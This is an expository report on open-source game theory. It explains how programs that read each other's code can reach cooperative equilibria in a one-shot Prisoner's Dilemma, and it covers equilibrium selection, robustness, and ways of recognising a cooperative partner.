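# Equilibrium selection, fragility and exploitability among programs that cooperate by reading each other's code

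## Programs that read each other's code before they act

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action, and each program reads the other player's program before it chooses the action. Economists, logicians and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, mainly because they allow cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once between strangers, where ordinary game theory predicts none. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the subject open-source game theory. They have in mind both software that can inspect other software and institutions, such as companies, that can read one another's bylaws.

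### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, explains the dilemma with money in his interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Each of two players either has 3 paid to the other player (cooperation, C) or takes 1 for himself (defection, D), and each cares only about his own total. A player therefore gets 3 if the other cooperates, plus 1 if he himself defects. In each cell below, player 1's payoff comes first.

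| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

All the worked examples use these payoffs. Other authors use different numbers. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) require only that the payoff be highest for defecting against a cooperator, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector.

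A player always gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating: 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither player would gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here, although both players would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated. Since they meet only once, neither can threaten to retaliate in a later round.

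### The rules of the program game

The program game puts one step before the dilemma.

1. Each player writes a program and submits it without having seen the other player's program.
2. A computer hands each program the full text of the other one.
3. The computer runs both programs, and each returns C or D. A program may flip coins on the way.
4. The players receive the payoffs in the table for the two actions that their programs returned.

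Only the programs read each other's code. Players cannot revise their programs after learning what the opponent submitted, so any response they want to make to a particular kind of opponent must already be in the code. Programs can usually read their own code as well. This is convenient but adds no assumption, because a programmer can always write a program that reproduces its own source code (a "quine").

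A program that reads another program may run forever, and the rules have to cover that case. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz allowed only programs in a simple language without loops, so that every program halts, and assumed a heavy penalty for any player who submits a faulty one. Duclaux and colleagues restrict the players to a set of programs in which every program halts against every other. Oesterheld mentions a third convention in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), which is to assign a default action, such as D, to a program that never returns one. The examples here use this convention with D as the default, so a program that never returns an action counts as a defector.

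A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. It is a Nash equilibrium like any other, except that the players choose among programs instead of actions. The simplest candidates ignore what they read:

```
CooperateBot(opponent):
    return C

DefectBot(opponent):
    return D
```

If one player submits CooperateBot and the other DefectBot, the outcome is (C, D) and the payoffs are 0 and 4. A pair of DefectBots is an equilibrium, since no program can get more than 1 against an opponent that always defects. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium outcome in the new game, but it is no longer the only one.

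### Cooperating with an exact copy

CliqueBot makes its action depend on the opponent's text:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent's code is identical to my code: return C
    else: return D
```

Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. The texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. Now let one player switch to any other program at all. The texts no longer match, so the remaining CliqueBot defects. The player who switched gets 0 if his new program cooperates and 1 if it defects:

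max(0, 1) = 1 < 3.

Switching lowers his payoff by at least 2, whichever program he picks, and the same holds for the other player. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium with mutual cooperation in a game played only once.

Several people found this program separately. Preston McAfee described it in 1984 in terms of recursion theory, the study of computable functions, and Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave a version in the programming language BASIC. Ariel Rubinstein presented it in his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*. Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read, and his example was two programmers who each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. He also proved that the same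 method supports a very wide range of other outcomes, most of them less attractive than mutual cooperation. Credit for the idea varies. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard, although McAfee's paper appeared first.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) recounts an older argument for cooperation. In the 1960s, Anatol Rapoport held that two rational players who know each other to be rational will reason alike and therefore act alike, so both should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality". Many decision theorists reject the argument because a player's choice does not cause the other player to choose the same. Cooperation in the program game does not depend on this argument, because CliqueBot cooperates by comparing two texts and the calculation above assumes only ordinary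 self-interest. In 1987, Ken Binmore considered players who exchange their code and still judged cooperation in the dilemma irrational.

CliqueBot's weakness is that a single extra space in one of the two texts makes both programs defect. Later programs look at what the opponent's code does, which they can determine in two main ways.

### Searching for a proof

A program can try to prove a theorem about its opponent. The proof is a formal one, in a system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, which is rich enough to express statements about what any given program will return. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", works as follows:

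```
DupocBot(opponent):
    search for a proof that opponent(DupocBot) = C
    if the search finds one: return C
    else: return D
```

Barasz and colleagues published this program in 2014 under the name FairBot. Their idealised version cooperates whenever a proof of any length exists. No real program can do this, because no general method can decide whether a statement has a proof. Critch (2016) showed that the main result still holds when the program stops after examining all proofs up to some fixed, sufficiently large length. In the simplest version, the program checks every string of characters in alphabetical order to see whether it is a valid proof, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues concede that this is very inefficient and expect practical versions to use better search methods.

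When DupocBot meets its own copy, each program cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other cooperates. This looks like an endless regress, so it seems that both searches should fail and both programs should defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, over several talks, what would happen. After five minutes of discussion, around 95% guessed defection.

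Löb's theorem, a result from logic, shows that they were wrong. It states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", then the system can prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". If this statement has a proof, DupocBot will find the proof and return C, which makes the statement true. This conditional is easy to prove from the code, so by Löb's theorem the statement has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues attribute the discovery to Vladimir Slepnev, who had worked it out in an unpublished draft.

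The pair is also an equilibrium, because no player can get more than 3 against DupocBot if the formal system proves no falsehoods. A player could get more only by defecting while DupocBot cooperates, but DupocBot cooperates only when it has a proof that the player cooperates.

None of this depends on cooperation being the better outcome. The argument would work for any action that a program takes upon finding a proof that its opponent takes the same action. CupodBot, "cooperate unless proof of defection", shows the consequence:

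```
CupodBot(opponent):
    search for a proof that opponent(CupodBot) = D
    if the search finds one: return D
    else: return C
```

CupodBot never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it, and it cooperates whenever it is in doubt, so it seems the friendlier of the two programs. But two CupodBots with a long enough search defect against each other, by the same use of Löb's theorem with cooperation and defection exchanged. The search limit matters here too. When CupodBot plays DefectBot in an example from Critch and colleagues, no proof of DefectBot's behaviour fits within a limit of 10 characters, so CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof, defects and gets 1.

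Critch and colleagues also introduced a program that looks for something weaker than proof of the opponent's cooperation. The name CIMCIC stands for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent":

```
CIMCIC(opponent):
    search for a proof that
        if CIMCIC(opponent) = C, then opponent(CIMCIC) = C
    if the search finds one: return C
    else: return D
```

CIMCIC's cooperation with an exact copy of itself is much easier to explain than DupocBot's. CIMCIC has to prove that if it cooperates, its opponent cooperates. Against a copy, both halves of that conditional are the same statement, and every statement implies itself. CIMCIC is also safe against defectors. If it cooperates, it has proved the conditional and made the first half true, so the opponent must cooperate too.

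PrudentBot, from the 2014 paper, adds a second test to DupocBot's:

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    search for a proof that opponent(PrudentBot) = C
    search for a proof that opponent(DefectBot) = D
    if both searches succeed: return C
    else: return D
```

The second test excludes CooperateBot, which cooperates even with DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore gets 4 against an unconditional cooperator, where DupocBot gets only 3, and it still cooperates with its own copy. The second search has to use a slightly stronger system than the first, namely Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including the false one that DefectBot cooperates, so without the added assumption the search could never prove that a proof-searching opponent such as DupocBot defects against DefectBot. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues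 note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a shorter version of the same work, that PrudentBot could not cooperate with itself if both searches used equally strong systems.

### Running the opponent's program

Proofs about programs are hard to find, and a more direct approach is to run the opponent's program and copy the action it returns. This would work well if the players submitted in turn, because the second player would see the first program and know that it copies his action. But if the players submit simultaneously, two copies of such a program run each other forever. Neither returns an action, so both count as defectors and each player gets 1.

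Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, removed the problem with a biased coin:

```
ε-grounded FairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε: return C
    otherwise: run opponent(ε-grounded FairBot)
               and return the same action
```

Here ε is a small probability, such as 0.01. When two of these programs meet, each cooperates immediately with probability ε and otherwise simulates the other and copies its action. The simulated program follows the same rule, so the simulations form a chain. Each run has probability ε of being the last, so the chain ends with probability 1. Its average length is 1/ε runs, which for ε = 0.01 is 100 runs, made up of the original run and 99 simulations. The last program in the chain returns C and every program above it copies that C, so both players cooperate with probability 1.

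Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) develop this comparison in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, where each simulation corresponds to one round.

The payoffs determine how small ε has to be. Suppose one player keeps ε-grounded FairBot and the other submits DefectBot. DefectBot always gets 1 from defecting, plus 3 more in the fraction ε of cases where its opponent cooperates blindly, for an average of 1 + 3ε. This exceeds the 3 from mutual cooperation only if ε is greater than 2/3, the limit that Oesterheld gives in his 2022 note. The same limit applies to a program that defects with probability q. It gains q and loses 3(1 − ε)q, since the opponent copies the defection in all but the fraction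 ε of cases, so it benefits only if ε is greater than 2/3.

### Writing for an unknown opponent

The equilibrium results all concern whether a player, given the other player's program, could do better than to submit a suitable partner for it. In practice, a designer rarely knows the opposing program, which someone else writes, possibly years earlier and without any contact. That program may be naive, like CooperateBot, or hostile, either openly, like DefectBot, or behind code that looks cooperative. It may also be a conditional cooperator, meaning a program whose cooperation depends on the opponent's code, but one that applies a different test from the designer's own. For example, a CliqueBot from another author will defect against the designer's program.

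A program is unexploitable if it never cooperates while its opponent defects, whoever the opponent is. CliqueBot is unexploitable, and so are DupocBot, CIMCIC and PrudentBot, provided that their proof systems prove no falsehoods. The ε-grounded FairBot falls just short because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. DefectBot is also unexploitable, because it never cooperates, so the property alone is worth little.

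A program's breadth of cooperation is the set of opponents with which it reaches mutual cooperation. DefectBot's set is empty, and CliqueBot's contains only exact copies of CliqueBot. DupocBot's set contains every program whose cooperation DupocBot can prove within its search limit.

The field is the collection of opponent programs, with their shares, that a program actually meets. The field decides what breadth is worth. Take two fields in which half of the opponents are DefectBots and the other half are CliqueBots, all with the same text, and DupocBots. With the standing payoffs, the average results are these:

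| Program submitted | 50% DefectBot, 30% CliqueBot, 20% DupocBot | 50% DefectBot, 20% CliqueBot, 30% DupocBot |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| DefectBot | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CliqueBot | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| DupocBot | 1.4 | 1.6 |

In the left-hand field, for example, DupocBot scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, because it ends in mutual defection with both DefectBot and CliqueBot. CliqueBot scores higher there, but only if its designer knows the exact text that the other CliqueBots share. If a tenth of the opponents change from CliqueBot to DupocBot, DupocBot scores higher.

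## Choosing which outcome to aim at

Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate because the program's instruction for a matching opponent is "return C". If that instruction were different, two copies of the altered program would in many cases also be in equilibrium. A designer therefore has to decide both how the program should recognise a partner and what it should do with one.

### The program folk theorem

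Tennenholtz proved that the payoffs players can get in a program equilibrium are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational. A pair of payoffs is feasible if the players can get it on average by choosing their actions independently, with or without randomising. It is individually rational if each player gets at least his threat point, which is the highest payoff he can secure when the other player tries to minimise it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the harshest thing a player can do is defect, and the best reply is to defect too, so each player's threat point is 1.

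No equilibrium can give a player less than 1, because he could switch to DefectBot and be sure of at least that much. The harder half of the theorem is that every feasible pair of payoffs of at least 1 each is the outcome of some program equilibrium. Tennenholtz's construction extends CliqueBot. Both players submit the same text, which contains a target action for each role and a punishment for each player in case his program differs. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, such a program (TargetBot, for short) looks like this:

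```
TargetBot(opponent):
    if opponent's code differs from my code: return D
    if I am player A: return C with probability p, otherwise D
    if I am player B: return C with probability q, otherwise D
```

A player who submits anything else meets defection and gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching if the target gives both of them at least 1. Since a player gets 1 when he defects and 3 when the other cooperates, the average payoffs at the target are:

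- A: (1 − p) + 3q
- B: (1 − q) + 3p

A's payoff is at least 1 when p ≤ 3q, and B's is at least 1 when q ≤ 3p. Two copies of TargetBot are therefore in equilibrium whenever each player cooperates at least a third as often as the other. Infinitely many pairs of cooperation rates meet this condition.

Game theorists call such results folk theorems, after an older theorem for repeated games, where players punish a deviation in later rounds. Programs can punish it within a single round because the deviation is visible in the opponent's code. Players who share a source of random numbers can also coordinate their random choices. This makes further payoffs feasible in many games, so *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* treats that case separately. Coordination adds no feasible payoffs in this Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player's payoff is the sum of a part that depends on his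 own action and a part that depends on the other's.

### A lopsided equilibrium

Oesterheld gives an example in his interview with Filan. Player A cooperates 60% of the time and player B always cooperates. With the standing payoffs, the averages are:

- A: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4
- B: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8

B might prefer to cooperate less, but any program that did so would have a different text, so A's program would always defect and B would get at most 1 instead of 1.8. A would lose even more by switching. The arrangement is therefore an equilibrium, although A takes most of the benefit. A could take even more. If A cooperated only a third of the time, A would average 3.67 and B exactly 1, and B would still gain nothing by switching. If A cooperated less often than that, B would do better with DefectBot.

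With p and q both at zero, TargetBot always defects. Mutual defection is an equilibrium even if the programs don't compare texts, as in the earlier example of two DefectBots. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that whenever two actions form a Nash equilibrium of the original game, the two programs that always play those actions form a program equilibrium.

This does not settle which program the designer should submit, because an equilibrium is a property of a pair of programs and the designer writes only one of them. DefectBot, CliqueBot and the 60% program are all best replies to copies of themselves, so the best choice depends on the opposing program, which the designer does not know. If one player submits CliqueBot and the other submits the 60% program, both get a payoff of only 1, even though each program would be in equilibrium with its own copy.

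*Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) calls this a weak point of the folk theorem for repeated games, which also has no mechanism for selecting one outcome. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) call equilibrium selection "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem", and they look for ways to compare games without predicting which equilibrium the players will reach.

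### Criteria for narrowing the choice

Game theory has several criteria for preferring one equilibrium to another. The outcomes below are all program equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used throughout this report.

| How often A and B cooperate | Payoffs (A, B) | Pareto efficient | Equal payoffs | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never, never | 1, 1 | no | yes | 0 |
| 50%, 50% | 2, 2 | no | yes | 1 |
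| 33⅓%, always | 3.67, 1 | yes | no | 0 |
| 60%, always | 3.4, 1.8 | yes | no | 1.92 |
| Always, always | 3, 3 | yes | yes | 4 |

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other feasible outcome would give one player more without giving the other less. Most work on program equilibrium looks for efficient equilibria, often explicitly, as Oesterheld remarks. Efficiency rules out mutual defection and every outcome in which both players sometimes defect, because both would gain if each cooperated a little more often. But it does not rule out the 60% equilibrium, since moving from there to full cooperation would lower A's payoff by 0.4. For the same reason, mutual cooperation is not "payoff dominant", which means better for everyone than all other equilibria.

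Symmetry, by contrast, excludes the 60% equilibrium but keeps mutual defection. The two players are in identical positions, so nothing in the game justifies favouring A over B. They could make the 60% arrangement fair by tossing a coin for the role of A, but each would then average only 2.6. Efficiency and symmetry together leave only mutual cooperation.

The Nash bargaining solution selects mutual cooperation in one step. It picks the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If they would both defect without an agreement, the product for mutual cooperation is (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4. The 60% equilibrium gives only 2.4 × 0.8 = 1.92, and no other outcome exceeds 4.

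This agreement depends on the players' having equal stakes. Suppose A's cooperation were worth 6 to B rather than 3, and nothing else changed. Mutual cooperation would give 3 to A and 6 to B, so symmetry would no longer apply. The Nash solution would still select mutual cooperation. A rule that gives both players the same gain would have A cooperate only 57% of the time, for about 3.43 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the largest gain he could hope for, would set A's rate at 87.5%, for payoffs of 3.125 and 5.25. All three outcomes are efficient program equilibria. Two designers who both wanted a fair and efficient outcome could still submit programs that defect against each other (a later section covers such clashes).

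The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea of a focal point, an outcome that people expect each other to choose because it stands out. Among the efficient outcomes, full cooperation stands out more than a cooperation rate of 60%. Unfortunately, mutual defection also stands out, because it is the textbook solution of the Prisoner's Dilemma and DefectBot is about the simplest program possible. Which outcome stands out also depends on who the designers are and what they have read, so no one can calculate a focal point from the payoffs alone.

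Risk dominance, a criterion from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, favours the equilibrium that is safer for a player who is unsure what the other will do. For a symmetric game with two actions and two equilibria, *Playing it Safe* (2023) defines the risk-dominant action as the one with the higher average payoff when the other player takes each action with probability 1/2. CliqueBot averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and DefectBot averages (1 + 1)/2 = 1, so a designer using this test would choose CliqueBot.

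The test can also go against efficiency. Take ε-grounded FairBot with ε set at 0.6, which is still below the limit of 2/3, so that two copies are in equilibrium and get 3 each:

| | Against ε-grounded FairBot | Against DefectBot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-grounded FairBot (ε = 0.6) | 3 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| DefectBot | 2.8 | 1 | 1.9 |

Mutual defection is now the risk-dominant equilibrium, even though it gives each player only a third of the payoff from mutual cooperation. Risk dominance and payoffs favor different equilibria whenever ε is above 1/2. At ε = 0.01, ε-grounded FairBot is risk-dominant by a wide margin, which gives a designer another reason to keep ε small.

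When the two players' payoffs differ, Harsanyi and Selten compare products. For each equilibrium, they multiply what each player would lose by switching alone to the other equilibrium's strategy. If one program aims at mutual cooperation and the other at the 60% outcome, both players get 1. The product is 4 for mutual cooperation and 1.92 for the 60% outcome, as in the Nash bargaining solution, so mutual cooperation wins again. Risk dominance compares average payoffs, which is a limitation for cautious designers. *Playing it Safe* points out that the classic result in favour of risk dominance does not establish whether the selection survives changes in the players' aversion to risk.

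Harsanyi and Selten combined several of these criteria into one procedure. *General Social Agents* (2025) describes it as filtering equilibria by efficiency, then symmetry, then risk dominance, with a further method to settle any ties. The study applied a slightly modified version to a large collection of games and obtained a single prediction for 1,487 of them. Where a game had several symmetric equilibria, the procedure selected a payoff-dominant one in 328 games and a risk-dominant one in 1,026. In the program game with the standing payoffs, the first two filters leave only mutual cooperation, but they don't determine which program text a designer should submit. Two designers who both aim at mutual cooperation but write their CliqueBots differently still end in mutual defection.

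### No program is best against every opponent

Weak dominance applies to programs directly and requires no guess about the opponent. One program weakly dominates another if it never does worse, whatever the opponent, and does better against at least one. At first CliqueBot seems to dominate DefectBot:

| Opponent | CliqueBot gets | DefectBot gets |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 4 | 4 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
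| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 |

If these three were the only programs allowed, nobody would have a reason to prefer DefectBot. But players may submit any program, including this one:

```
AntiCliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent's code is identical to CliqueBot's: return D
    else: return C
```

Against AntiCliqueBot, CliqueBot gets 1 and DefectBot gets 4. Barasz and colleagues use an opponent of this kind to show that no program can do at least as well as every other program against every opponent. For any program X, someone could also write an opponent that cooperates only with the exact text of X. Against that opponent, X gets at least 3 and every other program gets at most 1, so weak dominance eliminates no program, not even CooperateBot.

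The difficulty remains when programs respond only to what they can prove about their opponent's behaviour, as DupocBot and PrudentBot do. Barasz and colleagues report that if two such programs ever act differently, a third program of the same type cooperates with one and defects against the other. Their example is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, and so rewards behaviour that a sensible designer avoids.

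Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice. That seems reasonable, and AntiCliqueBot is hardly more likely, since every defector can exploit it. But rewarding an arbitrary feature of the opponent's code is not unusual. Every CliqueBot does this by cooperating only with one exact text. Designers can exclude the odd opponents and look for dominance among the rest, but they are then assuming that their program won't meet the ones they excluded.

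### Robustness has no formal definition

Most later work on program equilibrium also aims for robustness, which a designer facing strangers seems to need. Critch used the word in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) for equilibria that do not depend on testing whether two programs are equal, and Barasz and colleagues use it similarly. Yet Oesterheld, whose own 2018 paper has "robust program equilibrium" in its title, said in the 2026 interview that the phrase stands for an intuition many researchers find compelling rather than a solution concept like "Nash equilibrium". When he and his co-authors presented their later work at a conference, a game theorist told them he found the lack of a formal definition strange.

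The standard refinements of Nash equilibrium do not fill the gap, and one of them, strictness, ranks equilibria in the wrong order. An equilibrium is strict if a player who switches programs always does worse. A pair of CliqueBots is strict because a player would lose at least 2 by switching. A pair of DupocBots is not, because a player could switch to CooperateBot and still get 3. By this measure the CliqueBots are the more stable pair, even though a stray space in one program can break their cooperation. Strictness requires every change of program to lower the player's payoff, whereas researchers who speak of robustness want harmless changes to leave it the same.

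Requiring a program to treat two opponents alike if they behave alike is a natural repair, but not a sufficient one. Barasz and colleagues define this property precisely. CliqueBot lacks it, but CooperateBot and DefectBot both have it because they treat all opponents alike. Filan raises another problem, which arises when two programmers each write a CliqueBot with different source code. Each program cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against the other program. The two therefore behave differently, and the requirement gives neither a reason to cooperate with the other.

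Any full definition would also have to specify which deviations are harmless and how severely a program should respond to the rest. Oesterheld's example is an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time. Always defecting against it seems excessive, but ignoring the deviation would encourage others to write programs that cooperate only 90% of the time. He expects the right response to depend on the game.

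## Recognising a partner without requiring identical code

A designer who aims at mutual cooperation still has to decide which programs count as partners. Two people who write a CliqueBot independently will rarely produce the same text. Another author's version might look like this:

```
CliqueBot2(other):
    # cooperate with copies
    if other's code differs from my code: return D
    else: return C
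```

Two programs that cooperate only with identical code will both defect if one has an added comment, a renamed variable or reversed branches, even though they follow the same rule. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* gives the example of one program in C++ and the other in Python, which could never match however carefully they were written.

### The cost of exact matching

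Suppose every opponent is a CliqueBot, and there are k equally common versions of the text. A CliqueBot meets its own version with probability 1/k and gets 3. Otherwise it gets 1. Its expected payoff is

(1/k) × 3 + (1 − 1/k) × 1 = 1 + 2/k.

The expected payoff is 3 with one version, 2 with two and 1.2 with ten. If programmers make five two-way choices at random, such as tabs or spaces, there are 32 possible versions and the expected payoff falls to about 1.06. DefectBot would get 1 in the same field, so almost all of the benefit of cooperation is gone.

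A version used by a share s of the opponents gets 1 + 2s, so one that 70% use gets 2.4 and one that 10% use gets 1.2. A designer who knows the most common version should therefore copy it. Oesterheld notes in his interview with Filan that two people who can talk beforehand can agree on a program. Agreeing is much harder if they write at different times, especially if their programs do more than play the Prisoner's Dilemma.

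Howard raised a more basic objection, that two players with the same program are effectively one individual, so they are not really playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Van der Hoek and colleagues agree, which is partly why they look at what a program does instead of whether its code is identical to the other player's.

### Normalising the code

The smallest fix is to put both texts into a standard form before comparing them. A program can delete comments, reduce each run of spaces to one, rename variables in order of appearance and arrange all branches the same way. If both CliqueBots above include these steps, the differences between them disappear.

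However, the normalising code is part of the program, so both programs have to contain the same version of it. If one version renames variables and the other does not, the programs still differ after normalisation and both defect. Normalisation therefore handles small differences within a shared design, but not a partner that is a different kind of program or is written in another language.

An opponent can forge a match if the normaliser removes something that affects what the program does. In Python, for instance, indentation determines which lines belong to a branch. Suppose a designer deletes all spaces before comparing the texts, and his program ends like this:

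```
action = C
if the texts differ:
    note = "stranger"
    action = D
return action
```

Suppose a program cooperates with any opponent whose text matches its own once spaces are removed. In a language where indentation affects what the code does, an opponent can submit the same program with the line `action = D` moved to the left margin. That line now runs every time, so the opponent's program always defects. The two texts still match without their spaces, so the first program cooperates and gets 0. Accepting any text that is 99% identical would be no safer, because changing one letter turns "return C" into "return D".

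### Lists of accepted programs

A program can also carry the full texts of several other programs and cooperate with any of them. The listed programs can have any design and be written in any language, because the designer has read them in advance.

A program belongs on the list of programs to cooperate with only if it will cooperate in return. Listing every known version of CliqueBot would therefore be a mistake, because each would see that the opponent's text differs from its own and defect. The program with the list would cooperate and get 0, when it could have got 1 by defecting. DupocBot does qualify, because it can easily prove that a program with DupocBot's text on its list will cooperate with it.

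Two programs cannot recognise each other by each listing the other's full text, because each would have to be longer than the other. Their programmers could instead have each program generate the other's text, much as a quine generates its own, but they would have to write the two programs together. Otherwise only the later program can list the earlier one. A list also excludes any program written after it, even a copy of a listed program with one space added.

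An opponent cannot forge a full text, because a program with the same text does the same thing, provided it uses no outside information. Short fingerprints are less safe. If the list contains only 32-bit checksums, an opponent can add meaningless characters to a defecting program until its checksum matches. This takes about four billion attempts on average, which a computer can make quickly.

### Passwords and marker strings

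Authors who do not know each other's programs can still agree on a string to include in them:

```
MarkerBot(opponent):
    # I will cooperate with you
    if opponent's code contains the comment above: return C
    else: return D
```

MarkerBot accepts programs of any design, in any language, as long as their authors know the string. Filan recalls that many entrants used such strings in a contest he entered. He thinks simple text checks can be better than nothing for a program that can do little computation.

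The weakness is that anyone can paste the string into DefectBot. Suppose that all the programs in a field carry the marker, but a share s of them are defectors:

- MarkerBot gets 3(1 − s).
- A marked defector gets 4(1 − s) + s = 4 − 3s.

A marked DefectBot always gets 1 more than MarkerBot, the same advantage that defecting has in the original game. The marker therefore recreates the dilemma among the programs that carry it. Two MarkerBots are not in equilibrium, because either player could switch to a marked DefectBot and get 4 instead of 3. If more than two thirds of the marked programs are defectors, MarkerBot does worse than an unmarked DefectBot, which gets 1.

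Players can privately agree on a password that their programs use to recognise each other. This is safe against outsiders in the first game, because nobody can revise a program after seeing the opponent's code. After that, anyone who has read the code can copy the password into a new program. A digital signature on the program's whole text would not be valid for a different program, but the signer must first find out what the program does.

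### Comparing what programs do

The opposite approach is to ignore the text and cooperate with any functionally equivalent program, meaning one that returns the same action against every opponent. No general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent in this sense. A program that runs an arbitrary program X and then returns C is equivalent to CooperateBot only if X halts, so such a method could also decide whether any program halts, which is impossible.

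Even a perfect test would not help the two CliqueBots, because, as noted earlier, they behave differently:

| | Against CliqueBot | Against CliqueBot2 |
|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot returns | C | D |
| CliqueBot2 returns | D | C |

Suppose the two designers replace their text comparison with the perfect test, so that each program cooperates with exactly those programs that are equivalent to it. If the two new programs are equivalent, they cooperate with each other and do behave alike. If they are not, each cooperates with its own copies and defects against the other, so they do behave differently. Both cases are consistent, so the rule does not determine whether the two programs are equivalent.

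### Checking one property

A designer needs to know only whether the opponent's program will cooperate with his own, not whether the two are equivalent. Van der Hoek and colleagues proposed testing this with model checking, which engineers use to verify hardware and software. Model checking goes through the possible states of a finite system to see whether a given property holds.

In their version of the program game, players submit finite decision trees instead of ordinary programs. Each branch carries a condition on the players' actions, such as "the opponent cooperates", and the condition may refer to past, present or future actions. An outcome is coherent if every action in it satisfies the condition on its branch. There may be one coherent outcome, several or none:

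| Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| always | if and only if player 1 does | (C, C) |
| never | if and only if player 1 does | (D, D) |
| if and only if player 2 does | if and only if player 1 does | (C, C) and (D, D) |
| if and only if player 2 does | if and only if player 1 defects | none |

The wording of the condition no longer matters, so a player who writes "unless the opponent defects" gets the same outcomes as one who writes "if the opponent cooperates". An opponent also cannot fake this kind of partnership, because no coherent outcome has a player with this condition cooperating while the other defects. But the conditions still allow two such players to both defect, as the third row shows.

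When two players both use CIMCIC's condition, "cooperate if my cooperation implies the opponent's", only mutual cooperation is coherent. Van der Hoek and colleagues state that mutual defection is coherent too, but this appears to be a slip. By their definition, two players who defect should have cooperated, because the implication is true when its first half is false. Against DefectBot, no outcome is coherent, because a player who cooperates should have defected and one who defects should have cooperated. CIMCIC itself avoids this problem because it defects whenever it finds no proof.

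Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that exactly one outcome is coherent if no decision depends on itself through a chain of conditions. Players who respond only to past moves, as in tit for tat, meet this condition. A game played once has no past moves, so two players who each respond to the other's action always form a loop.

Checking whether a proposed outcome is coherent is quick, but deciding whether any coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This matters mainly with many players or long games, since two players in a single round have only four outcomes to check. The restriction to finite decision trees is a more serious problem for a designer. Someone would have to translate an ordinary program into such a tree before checking it, and an opponent could hide a defection in whatever the translation leaves out.

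### Behaviour as the basis for conditions

Most later work shares this approach's principle that a program's action should depend on what the opponent does, not on how the opponent's code is written. For the simulation-based programs in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, the benefit is that a player whose program always takes a certain action against them can switch to any other program that does the same without changing anyone's payoff.

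A program of this kind still needs something to select between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. ε-grounded FairBot does this by returning C with probability ε. If it returned D with that probability instead, two copies would always defect against each other, although each would still otherwise be copying its opponent.

Language models can also judge behaviour from code, with some errors. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6% of the time with the original code, and 84.2% after the researchers removed the comments and replaced all the names with meaningless strings, so it evidently did not depend much on helpful names. However, the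 strategies came from a public library that may have been in its training data. The test was also easier than a program game, because the strategies did not have to respond to an opponent's code.

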